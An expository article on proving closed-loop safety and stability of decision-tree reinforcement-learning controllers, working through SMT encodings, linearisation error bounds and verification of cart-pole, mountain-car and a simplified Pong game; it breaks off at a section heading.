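# Closed-loop stability and safety proofs for decision-tree reinforcement learning controllers

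## The controlled system: tree, plant and property

In reinforcement learning, a program uses trial and error and a numerical reward to learn which action to take in each state of a system. The resulting rule is called a policy. Most policies today are neural networks, but a smaller line of work uses decision trees, which are flow charts of comparisons ("is the pole's angle at most −0.014?") with an action at the end of every path.

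Much of this work aims to prove that a controller is stable or safe. A neural network can balance a pole a thousand times and still fail from the next starting state, and its size makes such a failure hard to rule out. A decision tree divides the state space into finitely many simple regions and applies one simple rule in each, so a solver can analyze the controller region by region. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses trees because they can represent very complex policies and existing tools can still verify them.

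Every closed-loop safety or stability proof takes three inputs: the tree, a model of the system under control (the plant), and a precise statement of the property. The plant model is needed because safety and stability are properties of whole trajectories, which depend on the plant as much as on the policy. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes many tools that leave out the plant and check only that the policy never picks a bad action in a given situation. It also explains that this check falls short because errors compound over a long run, so a policy can be robust at every step and still end in an accident.

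### The tree

Each inner node of the tree compares one state variable with a constant, sᵢ ≤ c. Each leaf holds an action. To find the action for a state s, start at the root, go left if the comparison holds and right if it does not, and stop at a leaf. The states that end up at the same leaf form its leaf region. Every comparison on the path keeps one side of a plane perpendicular to an axis, so the region is a box, possibly unbounded in some directions. The L leaf regions R₁, …, R_L do not overlap, and together they fill the state space. With aⱼ for the action at leaf j, the policy is

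π(s) = a₁·1[s ∈ R₁] + … + a_L·1[s ∈ R_L],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is a piecewise-constant policy. A tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ leaves, and several of them may share an action. Some trees have a linear function of the state at each leaf in place of a constant.

Verification tools for neural networks do not carry over directly to decision trees. *Verification of AI-controlled systems* (Schilling, 2023) contrasts a network, which produces infinitely many, continuously varying actions, with a tree, which produces finitely many and jumps between them. Two almost identical states on either side of a threshold can get opposite control actions.

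### Where the trees come from

Standard tree learners need examples labeled with correct answers, but reinforcement learning supplies only rewards. VIPER (Bastani et al.) gets the labels from a neural network that has already learned the task. In each round it runs the current policy (the network in round one, the latest tree after that), records the states visited and labels each with the network's action. It adds these pairs to those from earlier rounds, draws a training set from the combined data and fits a tree with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm. After the last round it keeps the tree that does best in cross-validation. Running the tree adds training examples from states that the tree reaches through its own mistakes and that the network would rarely visit.

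The draw from the pile favours some states over others. VIPER picks a state with probability proportional to

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the future reward from taking action a in s and following the network afterwards, and V(s) is the future reward from following the network throughout. The difference is the cost of the worst possible mistake in s. If one wrong push means that the pole falls, the cost is large; if the next push can repair the damage, it is close to zero. The tree then spends its leaves where errors are expensive. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, against 7,967 for DAgger, the older imitation algorithm on which it builds, which treats all mistakes alike.

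A tree trained to imitate a network is a different function from the network and may control the plant worse. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) shows a severe loss of performance on a pendulum task and avoids it by training the tree directly. Gradient methods need slopes, but the output of a comparison jumps from 0 to 1 with no useful slope anywhere. The paper's method, SYMPOL, computes each comparison as a smooth S-shaped function and then rounds it to 0 or 1. It selects the variable to compare by setting the largest of several weights to 1 and the others to 0. It then computes gradients as if these hard steps were not there, a technique called a straight-through estimator. The policy is therefore an ordinary hard tree throughout training, and PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm,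 can adjust its thresholds, variables and leaf actions. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) stresses that PPO needs no modification. The resulting trees are small, with about 50 nodes on average.

Neither method guarantees anything about how the tree will behave. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina et al., 2023) points to tools that convert a table of state-action pairs into an equivalent tree, so a table with a safety guarantee yields a tree with the same guarantee. For nonlinear plants, though, it is generally unclear how to get such a table, so the tree needs to be checked after training.

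### The plant and the closed loop

In discrete time, the plant model is a function f that gives the next state, s′ = f(s, a), after action a in state s. In continuous time, it is a differential equation, ṡ = f(s, a), where ṡ is the state's rate of change. A continuous plant also needs a control period τ. The controller reads the state at times 0, τ, 2τ and so on, and holds each action until the next reading. Schilling and colleagues define a tree-controlled system as a triple (f, T, τ) of differential equation, tree and control period.

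Substituting the policy into the plant removes the action from the equation:

s′ = f(s, π(s)).

This closed-loop map takes each state to its successor. For a continuous plant, the successor is the solution of the differential equation after time τ, with the action held at π(s). The map is deterministic, so the starting state fixes the entire trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …. A simulator draws the starting state at random, whereas a proof must hold for every starting state in a set S₀.

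Suppose now that the plant is affine, s′ = As + Ba + c, with fixed matrices A and B and a fixed vector c. Inside leaf region Rⱼ the action is the constant aⱼ, so

s′ = As + (Baⱼ + c) for all s in Rⱼ.

The bracket is a constant vector, so the closed loop is a linear function plus a constant on each of finitely many boxes, which makes it piecewise affine. All the pieces share the matrix A, so constant leaves shift the motion but cannot change how fast two states in the same leaf region drift apart. A linear leaf, a = Kⱼs + kⱼ, changes the matrix to A + BKⱼ. If the plant is also piecewise affine, like a ball that bounces off walls, its boundaries cut the leaf regions into smaller polyhedra and the closed loop remains piecewise affine. This form suits solvers because "s lies in this polyhedron" and "s′ is this affine function of s" are both sets of linear constraints.

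A one-dimensional example shows most of what can happen. Take the plant x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u and the tree "if x ≤ 0 then u = +1, else u = −1". Left alone, x grows by a tenth at every step. The closed loop is

x′ = 1.1x + 0.1 if x ≤ 0, and x′ = 1.1x − 0.1 if x > 0.

From x = 0.5 the state moves to 0.45, 0.395 and 0.3345, drops below zero at the eighth step, and then keeps moving around zero without settling, because 0 itself maps to 0.1. At x = 1 the push cancels the growth. Above 1 the growth is larger than the push, so a state that starts at 1.2 moves to 1.22, then 1.242, and never comes back.

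### The properties

An invariant set is a set I that the closed loop never leaves once inside:

f(s, π(s)) ∈ I for all s ∈ I.

In the example, [−1, 1] is invariant because the closed loop maps (0, 1] into (−0.1, 1] and [−1, 0] into [−1, 0.1]. This one-step check proves that a state starting in [−1, 1] stays there at all future steps. If an invariant set I contains S₀ and does not intersect the unsafe set E, the system never reaches E from S₀.

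Bounded safety covers only a horizon of n steps:

for all s₀ ∈ S₀ and all t ≤ n: sₜ ∉ E.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) calls this bounded formula an invariance constraint, so "invariance" in a paper does not always mean a claim about unlimited time.

A reach-avoid property adds a goal set G, which every trajectory must reach without entering E on the way:

for all s₀ ∈ S₀ there is a k ≤ n with sₖ ∈ G, and sₜ ∉ E for all t ≤ k.

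For a continuous plant, t has to range over every instant up to nτ. Schilling and colleagues give the example of a quadrotor flying along a corridor. The quadrotor can leave the corridor after one reading and return before the next, so checking only the sampled instants would miss the violation.

Stability is about the long run. The system is stable at a target state s* if there is a region of attraction U around s* such that

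sₜ → s* as t → ∞, for all s₀ ∈ U.

The usual proof produces a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere in U, and which decreases along every trajectory in U. V plays the same role as energy in a pendulum with friction.

Two more terms concern the verifier. The reachable set at step t, written Sₜ, follows from the recursion Sₜ₊₁ = {f(s, π(s)) : s ∈ Sₜ}. Exact computation is often infeasible, so many methods compute an over-approximation, a larger set Ŝₜ ⊇ Sₜ of some convenient shape. If Ŝₜ ∩ E = ∅ for every t ≤ n, the real trajectories avoid E as well. If Ŝₜ does touch E, the offending states may all lie in the surplus, and the alarm may be false. A method is sound if

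verdict "safe" ⇒ the property holds for the given model.

The accuracy of the plant model matters a good deal in practice, because a sound method applied to the wrong model gives a proof that is correct for that model but may not hold for the real system.

### Why test runs do not settle the matter

Each of these properties is a claim about every starting state in an infinite set, but a test run covers only one. In the one-dimensional example, let S₀ = [−1, 1.001] and call |x| > 2 unsafe. Every start above 1 eventually fails, but these starts make up only about 0.05 per cent of S₀. Fifty runs from random starts have about a 97.5 per cent chance of missing them all, and a thousand runs have about a 61 per cent chance. Runs of 50 steps would never show a failure, because even from the worst start, 1.001, the state needs 73 steps to pass 2.

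Bastani and colleagues trained a decision-tree controller for a simplified Pong that had a perfect average score over 50 runs, but a solver then found a starting state from which it could lose. At 95 per cent confidence, 50 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent. König and colleagues report that high average return is also a poor proxy for safety. Testing can refute a bounded safety property with a single bad run, but it cannot refute stability, because no finite run shows whether a trajectory converges in the limit.

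### The cart-pole

The cart-pole, which goes back to Barto, Sutton and Anderson, is the most common plant in this literature. A cart slides on a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top, and the controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force to keep the pole upright. *Cart Pole*, a reference page for Gymnasium, a common library of test environments, lists four state variables: cart position p, cart velocity v, pole angle θ and the pole's angular velocity ω. Each starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05. The episode ends when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees (0.2095 radians), when the cart moves more than 2.4 from the centre, or after 500 steps (200 in the older version). The reward is 1 per step, so a perfect score means only that the pole and cart stayed within these limits until the time limit.

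The continuous-time equations, in the notation of Schilling and colleagues but with one correction, are

```
ṗ = v        v̇ = ψ − (φ cos θ)/22
θ̇ = ω        ω̇ = φ

ψ = (10u + 0.05 ω² sin θ) / 1.1
φ = (9.8 sin θ − ψ cos θ) / (2/3 − (cos² θ)/22)
```

with u = −1 for a push to the left and u = +1 for a push to the right. The constants are those of Gymnasium's environment, which OCaml's *package fehu* lists in its port: gravity 9.8, cart mass 1.0, pole mass 0.1, half the pole's length 0.5, force 10, time step 0.02.

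The tree has five nodes, three of them leaves, and a control period of 0.02. It first tests whether the pole leans left far enough (θ ≤ −0.014), then whether it swings left fast enough (ω ≤ −0.201). If either holds, it pushes the cart left, and otherwise it pushes right. Neither p nor v occurs in the tree or in the equations for θ and ω, so the pole's motion is a two-dimensional system of its own. The tree does nothing to keep the cart on its track, and Schilling and colleagues set out to prove only that |θ| stays within 0.06 radians, about 3.4 degrees. Their starting set is Gymnasium's box, [−0.05, 0.05] in all four variables, together with a second box that has p = v = 0, θ within ±0.025 and ω within ±0.2. They added the second box to make the problem harder.

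The correction changes the denominator of φ, which the paper prints as 2/3 + (5/11) cos² θ, to 2/3 − (cos² θ)/22. The corrected form comes from putting the constants above into the formula in the appliedAI Institute's *Source code for training_classical_control.inverted_pendulum*, which derives from Gymnasium's code and divides by the half-length times (4/3 − pole mass · cos² θ / total mass). If the pole starts upright with everything at rest, the tree pushes right and the pole begins to swing left. After one control period, ω is about −0.29 with the corrected denominator, which is below the threshold of −0.201, so the tree next pushes left. With the printed denominator, ω is only about −0.16, so the tree pushes right again. Because the two versions lead to different actions, a proof for one does not carry over to the other.

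## Unrolling the loop into a formula for an SMT solver

A safety proof has to cover infinitely many starting states. An SMT solver can cover them all by searching for a counterexample. The user describes a failing run as arithmetic constraints, and the solver decides whether any numbers satisfy them. If none do, no run fails. Hardware and software verification engineers call this technique bounded model checking because the formula covers a fixed number of steps.

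### Building the formula

For a horizon of T steps, the formula contains one vector of real unknowns for each state s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The solver may give these unknowns any values that satisfy the constraints.

The tree comes in leaf by leaf. The comparisons on the path from the root to a leaf, joined by "and", hold exactly in that leaf's region. The five-node cart-pole tree of Schilling and colleagues gives three such conjunctions:

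```
θ ≤ −0.014                    push left
θ > −0.014  and  ω ≤ −0.201   push left
θ > −0.014  and  ω > −0.201   push right
```

One step of the closed loop is then a case distinction over the leaves. For an affine plant,

step(s, s′) = ⋀ⱼ ( s ∈ Rⱼ ⇒ s′ = As + Baⱼ + c ),

where ⋀ⱼ joins the implications for all leaves with "and". A state lies in exactly one leaf region, so exactly one implication has a true premise, and that one fixes s′. The others hold automatically, because an implication with a false premise is true. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, a study of models that predict ground movement after earthquakes, uses an equivalent form in which each inner node becomes an "if, then, else" with the two subtrees nested inside it.

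The regions must not overlap, even at their edges. If a state on a shared boundary belonged to two leaves with different actions, the formula would require it to have two different successors. The solver would discard that state without warning, and the proof would miss states where the tree's output jumps. Writing ≤ on one side of the boundary and > on the other prevents this.

T copies of the step, a starting set and the negated property complete the formula:

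s₀ ∈ S₀ ∧ step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ step(s_T₋₁, s_T) ∧ (s₁ ∈ E ∨ … ∨ s_T ∈ E).

S₀ should not intersect E. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no start in S₀ leads into the unsafe set within T steps, which proves bounded safety. A solution lists the states s₀ to s_T, so it is a complete failing run that anyone can replay in a simulator. If the property is that every run reaches a goal, the last bracket instead requires that no state lies in the goal set.

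The solver's logical part tentatively assigns true or false to each comparison, which determines the leaf that applies at each step. An arithmetic part then checks whether the resulting linear inequalities have a common solution. If they do not, it returns a small set of conflicting inequalities, and the logical part drops every combination that contains this set, so one conflict can eliminate many leaf sequences. Kumar notes that the procedure always terminates with an answer for linear constraints over the real numbers. Termination is no longer guaranteed once the constraints contain sines and cosines.

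Solvers use exact arithmetic, while most trained models store 32-bit numbers, and rounding a threshold can send a nearby state to the other leaf. Kumar rounds the thresholds to 32 bits before building the formula and replays every counterexample on the original model. The closed-loop simulator also rounds at every step, so a proof in exact arithmetic leaves a little doubt about runs that pass very close to a threshold.

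### Two steps by hand

The one-dimensional plant from the previous section, with its tree "if x ≤ 0 then u = +1, else u = −1", is small enough to solve on paper. Take S₀ = [−1, 1] and call |x| > 1.12 unsafe. Two steps give

```
     −1 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1
and  (x₀ ≤ 0 ⇒ x₁ = 1.1x₀ + 0.1)  and  (x₀ > 0 ⇒ x₁ = 1.1x₀ − 0.1)
and  (x₁ ≤ 0 ⇒ x₂ = 1.1x₁ + 0.1)  and  (x₁ > 0 ⇒ x₂ = 1.1x₁ − 0.1)
and  (|x₁| > 1.12  or  |x₂| > 1.12)
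```

There are two leaves and two steps, hence four leaf sequences. Each sequence restricts x₀ to an interval and makes x₂ an affine function of x₀:

| Leaves visited | Range of x₀ | x₂ | Range of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ ≤ 0, x₁ ≤ 0 | [−1, −1/11] | 1.21x₀ + 0.21 | [−1, 0.1] |
| x₀ ≤ 0, x₁ > 0 | (−1/11, 0] | 1.21x₀ + 0.01 | (−0.1, 0.01] |
| x₀ > 0, x₁ ≤ 0 | (0, 1/11] | 1.21x₀ − 0.01 | (−0.01, 0.1] |
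| x₀ > 0, x₁ > 0 | (1/11, 1] | 1.21x₀ − 0.21 | (−0.1, 1] |

No value of x₂ comes near 1.12, and x₁ stays within [−1, 1] too. The formula is unsatisfiable, and two steps are safe.

Widening the starting set to [−1, 1.1] leaves the one-step formula unsatisfiable, because x₁ is at most 1.11. The two-step formula has a solution: x₀ = 1.1, x₁ = 1.11, x₂ = 1.121. Any other start in the set above about 1.0992 also gives a solution. The one-step proof is correct, but the system can still fail at step two, because a bounded proof covers only the steps up to its horizon.

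### A misprint in the published encoding

VIPER, the tree-extraction method from the previous section, comes with an encoding of this kind, and its printed version contains an error that anyone who reimplements it will run into. For regions S₁, …, S_k with one linear map βᵢ each, Bastani and colleagues write the step constraint as

φₜ = ⋁ᵢ ( sₜ₋₁ ∈ Sᵢ ⇒ sₜ = βᵢᵀsₜ₋₁ ),

with "or" between the implications where the encoding needs "and". With two or more regions this is always true. Try x₀ = 0.5 and x₁ = 100 in the example above. Since 0.5 is not ≤ 0, the implication for the left leaf is true, and an "or" needs only one true member. Any state may follow any other. One of the conference reviewers of Bastani and colleagues raised exactly this point after reading the authors' reply, but the "or" stayed in the conference version and in the revision of January 2019.

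The printed cart-pole property has a similar error. It joins "s₀ lies in S₀" and "the pole stays up" with "and", but it should be "if s₀ lies in S₀, then the pole stays up". As printed, any starting state outside S₀ violates the property, so its negation always has a solution.

Neither slip undermines the results. Both make the negated property easier to satisfy, so a solver given the printed formulas would always find a counterexample and never return "unsatisfiable". Bastani and colleagues did get that answer, so their program must have contained something stricter, presumably the conjunction. An encoding error is dangerous when it makes the negated property harder to satisfy by excluding successors that the plant can produce, because the solver can then miss a real counterexample and return "unsatisfiable" for an unsafe system.

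### Ten steps of cart-pole

For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues trained a network to drive the cart to the right while keeping the pole upright. They see this as a toy version of a walking robot that should run as fast as possible without ever falling over. VIPER extracted a tree with one test and two leaves, which uses only one of the four state variables and still earns the perfect score of 200.

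The starting set is Gymnasium's box, [−0.05, 0.05] in each variable. The property to prove is that the pole's deviation from upright never exceeds a limit y₀. Ideally this would hold forever and for the true equations of motion, but Bastani and colleagues cut the horizon to ten steps and replaced the plant with a linear approximation, f(s, a) ≈ As + Ba. Z3, an SMT solver, then proved this version in 1.5 seconds.

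The paper gives neither the step length nor the value of y₀. At Gymnasium's 0.02 seconds per step, the ten-step proof covers only 0.2 seconds of a 200-step episode that lasts 4 seconds. With Gymnasium's constants, a controller that pushes right at every step, starting upright and at rest, tips the pole past 12 degrees at step nine. If y₀ is Gymnasium's limit of 12 degrees, ten steps are therefore just enough to rule out a controller that never corrects the pole, but too few to rule out one that corrects it slightly wrongly. Later work proved a cart-pole bound for unlimited time and also found failures that appear only after step 10.

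### Bounding the linearisation error

The approximation is a separate problem, and a longer horizon would not fix it. Close to upright, sin θ is almost θ, cos θ is almost 1 and the term with ω² sin θ almost vanishes. Putting these into the cart-pole equations of the previous section gives

ω̇ ≈ 15.78θ − 14.63u.

Z3's result holds for a plant that follows the linearised equations exactly. Bastani and colleagues justify the linearisation by saying that the approximation is good while the pole's deviation is small. That is true, but without a bound on the approximation error, a real pole could cross the limit in a run where the linear pole stops just short of it.

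The repair is to work out the largest possible error and let the solver choose any error up to that size. Take the sine term with |θ| ≤ 0.2, which is a little under 12 degrees. The Taylor series gives

|sin θ − θ| ≤ |θ|³/6 ≤ 0.00134.

At θ = 0.2 the sine is 0.19867, so the actual error there is 0.00133, or two thirds of a per cent. In the formula, a new unknown zₜ takes the place of sin θₜ, with the constraint

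θₜ − 0.00134 ≤ zₜ ≤ θₜ + 0.00134.

All constraints remain linear. The true sine is always one of the values the solver may pick, so a result of "unsatisfiable" also holds for the true sine. But the solver can raise false alarms, because a solution may rely on a value of zₜ other than the true sine.

For cart-pole, the sine turns out to be the minor part of the error. It contributes about 0.02 rad/s² to ω̇ at θ = 0.2. The cosine multiplies the push, which is large, and 1 − cos 0.2 is 0.02, fifteen times the error in the sine. With the pole at 0.2, no angular velocity and a push to the right, the exact equation gives ω̇ = −11.18 and the linear one −11.48. Over the whole range |θ| ≤ 0.2 and |ω| ≤ 2, the total error for either push is at most 0.42. With Gymnasium's update rule, the step for ω becomes

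ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ + 0.02·(15.78θₜ − 14.63uₜ + eₜ), −0.42 ≤ eₜ ≤ 0.42.

This bound is valid only inside the range, so the formula must also count leaving the range as a failure. This reasoning is not circular, because the first step that leaves the range starts from a state inside it, where the bound applies.

For a fixed sequence of pushes, these errors shift the angle by at most 0.008 radians after ten steps, less than half a degree. VIPER's ten-step result would probably still hold after the repair, unless some run comes within about half a degree of y₀ or a small shift carries the state across the tree's threshold and changes the push. The solver would check both possibilities, since it considers every sequence of errors. The band allows larger shifts over longer horizons, because the unstable pole amplifies each error.

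All of this still treats Gymnasium's update rule as the plant. A proof about the differential equation needs another band to cover the time-stepping error. Under the differential equation, the first push from rest tilts the pole by about 0.003 radians, whereas the update rule leaves its angle at exactly zero.

Bastani and colleagues mention piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds on the plant as a way to avoid their approximations. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, use such bounds for mountain-car, a task in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must build up speed by rocking back and forth in a valley. The slope enters the velocity update through a cosine. Where the cosine curves downwards, the chord between the end points of a stretch lies below it and the tangent at the midpoint lies above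 it. Where it curves upwards, the chord lies above and the tangent below. Both lines are linear in the position. On a stretch of width h, each line is off by at most h²/8, so halving the width cuts this bound to a quarter but creates more cases.

### Trees behind a linear gate

Axis-parallel tests are a poor fit for some decision boundaries. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a square grid on which the best action changes across the diagonal. A VIPER tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase, so it needs 9 nodes on a 5 × 5 grid and 21 on a 10 × 10 grid. A single slanted test can represent the boundary at any grid size.

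Their model, a mixture of expert trees, combines several ordinary trees with a gate that decides how much each tree counts in a given state. With a weight vector wᵢ for tree i, the gate is

gᵢ(s) = exp(wᵢ·s) / Σₖ exp(wₖ·s).

Exponentials of the state are beyond what an SMT solver handles efficiently. Vasic and colleagues get round this with a variant, MoËTₕ, that uses only the tree with the highest gate value. All the gᵢ share the same denominator, and the exponential function is increasing, so the highest gᵢ belongs to the highest wᵢ·s. "Tree i is in charge" therefore amounts to

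wᵢ·s ≥ wₖ·s for every k,

which is a list of linear inequalities. A leaf region is now a box cut by the slanted planes of the gate, and the rest of the encoding stays as it was, provided that a fixed rule settles ties. The simplification is exact for MoËTₕ. It would be wrong for the softer version of the model, which averages the trees' outputs.

On cart-pole they checked the same property as VIPER, using the same ten steps and linear approximation. Every policy they tested passed. The proof took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds on a laptop processor with two trees, and up to 336 seconds with eight. The number of trees affected the time more than their depth did.

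MoËT produces a better policy that the same proof technique can still verify. All the best cart-pole models scored 200, but VIPER's best tree had depth 6 and agreed with the original network in about 97 per cent of states, while the best mixtures agreed in over 99 per cent. Those mixtures consisted of two trees of depth 0, so each tree always outputs the same action and the gate determines the action by choosing the tree. One such mixture pushes right whenever a weighted sum of the four state variables exceeds −1. The safety claim is no stronger than VIPER's and still covers only 0.2 seconds of a linearised plant at Gymnasium's step length.

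### Networks converted exactly into trees

Both VIPER and MoËT imitate a network, but even with 99 per cent agreement, a proof about the imitation does not carry over to the network, which may drop the pole in a state where the two disagree. Chang and colleagues avoid this problem by converting the network into a tree that gives the same action in every state. The solver can then check the tree while the network runs the plant.

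This works because the networks in question are piecewise affine. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(z, 0), so it is either off (output 0) or on (output z). Once every neuron's status is fixed, the whole network is an affine function of the state, and picking the action with the largest output takes only linear comparisons. The conversion builds the tree from the root downwards:

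1. Look for the first neuron that can be both off and on within the current node's region. Linear programs answer this. Split the region along the plane z = 0.
2. If there is no such neuron, look for two outputs that can each be the largest somewhere in the region, and split where they are equal.
3. If only one output can be the largest, make the node a leaf with that action.

The tests are slanted, like MoËT's gate. Chang and colleagues call these trees "soft decision trees", but each state follows a single path, so the solver can treat them as ordinary trees with linear tests.

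A small network from the paper shows why the solver benefits from a tree. It has one hidden neuron, with output z = max(x₁, 0), and three outputs: 0.001, 0 and z. Encoding it directly requires the extra unknown z, the constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x₁, and a choice between z = 0 and z = x₁, and the formula must then also encode how the outputs determine the action. The tree's formula needs only "action 3 if x₁ > 0.001, otherwise action 1". A larger network adds an unknown and a choice for every neuron, and the unrolled formula repeats all of them at every step.

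Splitting only where both sides can occur also keeps the tree much smaller than the raw number of on-off patterns. A mountain-car network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons has 2⁶⁴ patterns, about 18 billion billion. But 32 lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces, and the next layer cuts each piece into at most 529 more, which makes about 280,000 regions before the comparison of outputs. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, this bound is polynomial in the layer width, with an exponent that grows with the number of inputs. With cart-pole's four inputs, the same two layers allow up to 1.7 billion regions. These are worst cases. Every network that Chang and colleagues tried took less than a minute to convert, although the trees grew faster for cart-pole than for mountain-car.

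Their mountain-car property requires the car to reach the hilltop, at position 0.5, within T steps from any start at rest between −0.11 and −0.1. For cart-pole, the cart position and pole angle start anywhere in [−0.1, 0] with zero velocities, and the pole must be within 12 degrees of upright at step T. (The paper prints that inequality backwards.) This property constrains only the last step, so it is weaker than VIPER's, which constrains every step.

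The one-shot method puts all T copies from the unrolling described above into a single formula. On mountain-car, Chang and colleagues compared a network with one hidden neuron against its equivalent tree, which has three leaves. Verification exceeded the limit of 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours) at horizons above 38 steps for the network and above 64 for the tree. Both horizons are shorter than the roughly 105 steps that the mountain-car network imitated by Vasic and colleagues needed on average to reach the hilltop, though that network started from other positions. On cart-pole, verification did not finish within the limit beyond ten steps for any controller, whether network or tree. VIPER covered the same ten steps in 1.5 seconds, but with a two-leaf tree and a linear plant.

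Repeated copies of the tree seem to slow the solver more than the tree's size does. One of Kumar's models has 2,380 leaves across 100 trees, and a typical check of a single copy takes under 5 seconds. The comparison is loose because the times come from different solvers and constraints, but it fits the fact that the number of possible leaf sequences multiplies with every step.

The recursive method therefore replaces the single large formula with a series of smaller queries, each containing at most two copies of the controller. It computes a rectangle that contains every state reachable after one or two steps, uses this rectangle as the new starting set, and repeats. This is less precise than the single formula because each rectangle is an over-approximation, and its excess carries over into the next. False alarms become more likely as the horizon grows.

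Chang and colleagues ran this method for 200 steps of mountain-car and 25 steps of cart-pole (half a second at the usual step length). Replacing the network with the tree made the recursive check up to 21 times faster on mountain-car and up to twice as fast on cart-pole, and the speedup grew with the number of layers. These results are running times, not a list of controllers proved safe. However, computing an action with the tree takes longer as the network gets more layers, which is a good reason to keep the network in the loop and use the tree only for the proof.

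## Proving that a tree never loses a Pong-like game

The ten-step cart-pole proofs don't cover anything after the tenth step. A finite formula can still cover a game of any length if play keeps returning to the set of states it started from, because the same proof then applies again. Bastani and colleagues used this idea to prove that a decision tree never loses a simplified version of Pong.

### The game

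Toy Pong has one player, who slides a paddle along the bottom edge of a rectangular screen. A wall at the top replaces the opponent in the Atari game. The ball bounces off the top, the sides and the paddle, and the game ends when the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle. There is no friction and every bounce is elastic, so a bounce only reverses one component of the ball's velocity.

The state has five variables: the ball's position (x, y), its velocity (vₓ, v_y) and the position x_p of the paddle's centre. At each step the controller chooses left, right or stay. Five parameters define the game:

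- x_max = 30 is the width of the screen.
- y_max = 20 is its height.
- v_min = 1 is the lowest vertical speed of the ball, in units per step.
- v_max = 2 is the highest speed in either direction.
- L = 4 is half the paddle's length, so the paddle covers 8 of the 30 units.

The player loses if the ball arrives at y = 0 with |x − x_p| ≥ 4.

Away from the edges, each step adds vₓ to x and v_y to y. If x + vₓ exceeds 30, the ball has hit the right wall, so x′ = 60 − x − vₓ and vₓ′ = −vₓ. The other walls work the same way. The ball is rarely at exactly y = 0 when a step ends, so the model must compare the positions of the ball and paddle whenever the ball would cross that line. The tree moves only the paddle. Every piece of the closed loop is therefore affine, and the encoding from the previous section applies.

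### From 40 steps to unlimited play

The starting set Y₀ is the upper half of the screen, 10 ≤ y ≤ 20. The solver has to show that a ball starting in Y₀ is in Y₀ again after at most

t_max = ⌈2·y_max / v_min⌉ = 2·20/1 = 40 steps.

Suppose this holds for every start in Y₀. When the ball comes back, its new state is also in Y₀, so it comes back again within 40 steps, and so on forever. A lost ball never comes back, so the tree never loses. The 40-step horizon is longer than necessary. The slowest ball can travel the full height down and up again in that time, and a ball that falls from the top is back at the halfway line after 30 steps.

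Many starting states satisfy the condition immediately. For example, a ball at y = 15 that falls at speed 1 is still in the upper half one step later. This does not weaken the proof, because the ball eventually reaches a state from which the next step takes it out of the upper half, and it can then return only by bouncing off the paddle.

The minimum vertical speed keeps the horizon finite. A ball with a vertical speed of 0.01 would take 4,000 steps to make a round trip, and a ball with no vertical speed would bounce between the side walls forever. Since bounces preserve speed, a minimum imposed at the start holds for the whole game.

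The condition has no clause about missing the paddle, so the plant model has to ensure that a miss violates it. If the model let a missed ball bounce off the bottom edge, every ball would come back, and any controller would pass verification, even one that never moves the paddle. A missed ball must therefore stay lost, for instance by falling forever below the screen. If the model left the ball's next state unconstrained after a miss, the solver could put the ball anywhere and return counterexamples that cannot happen in the game.

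Bastani and colleagues simplified the proof in two ways. They used the solver to prove only that the ball is moving upwards at some point within the horizon, because a rising ball always reaches the upper half. They also considered only starting states in which the ball is falling, because a rising ball in the upper half soon hits the top wall and starts to fall. The proof then has to cover only a single fall and a single hit, which take about 20 steps at most.

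### The missing paddle speed

The argument for unlimited play depends on the paddle's speed, which the paper does not give. In an independent replication of Bastani and colleagues, on the Safe RL Team's website, the replicator first set the speed to 1, found the game impossible to play perfectly, and calculated that the paddle needs a speed of at least 1.5. In this replication, the ball starts at the centre of the screen and the paddle in the middle of the bottom edge. A ball that falls with a horizontal and vertical speed of 2 lands at x = 25 after five steps. A paddle with speed 1 misses it, because by then its centre is at 20 and its edge at 24.

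Even a paddle speed of 1.5 is too slow if the paddle can start anywhere. Y₀ restricts only the ball's height, so the paddle can start at the left wall with the ball at the right wall, at y = 10 and falling straight down at speed 2. The paddle then has five steps to bring its centre past 26, so it must move more than 5.2 units per step. Either the paddle in the verified game was that fast, or the solver checked a smaller starting set, such as one with the paddle in the middle. With a smaller set, the proof would cover the first return but not necessarily the second, because when the ball comes back to the upper half, the paddle is wherever the last shot left it.

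Starting the argument at the paddle avoids this. The starting set is then all states just after a successful hit, with the ball rising from some point on the paddle. The ball next lands 20 to 40 steps later, and a paddle with speed 1.5 can cross the whole screen in 20 steps. If every such state leads to another hit, the game never ends once the paddle has made its first hit. A separate query can cover the ball's first fall.

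### A perfect score and a counterexample

The teacher neural network had 600 neurons, according to the slides of Bastani and colleagues. Its average score over 50 runs was 250, the maximum number of steps. The tree that VIPER extracted from it has 31 nodes, 16 of them leaves, and also scored 250. The ball can make roughly 6 to 12 round trips in 250 steps, so 50 runs test a few hundred hits.

Z3 nevertheless found a start from which the tree loses. The ball begins near the edge of the screen (the right edge, according to the slides), and the paddle oscillates and may miss it. The paddle probably oscillates because a piecewise-constant policy cannot slow it down. If the tree moves the paddle right on one side of a threshold and left on the other, the paddle steps back and forth across the threshold even when the ball will land further out.

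The network does not lose from this start. Bastani and colleagues point out that it may well lose from others, which they had no way to check. Still, the tree made a mistake here that its teacher did not, and their identical scores did not reveal it.

### Two repairs by hand

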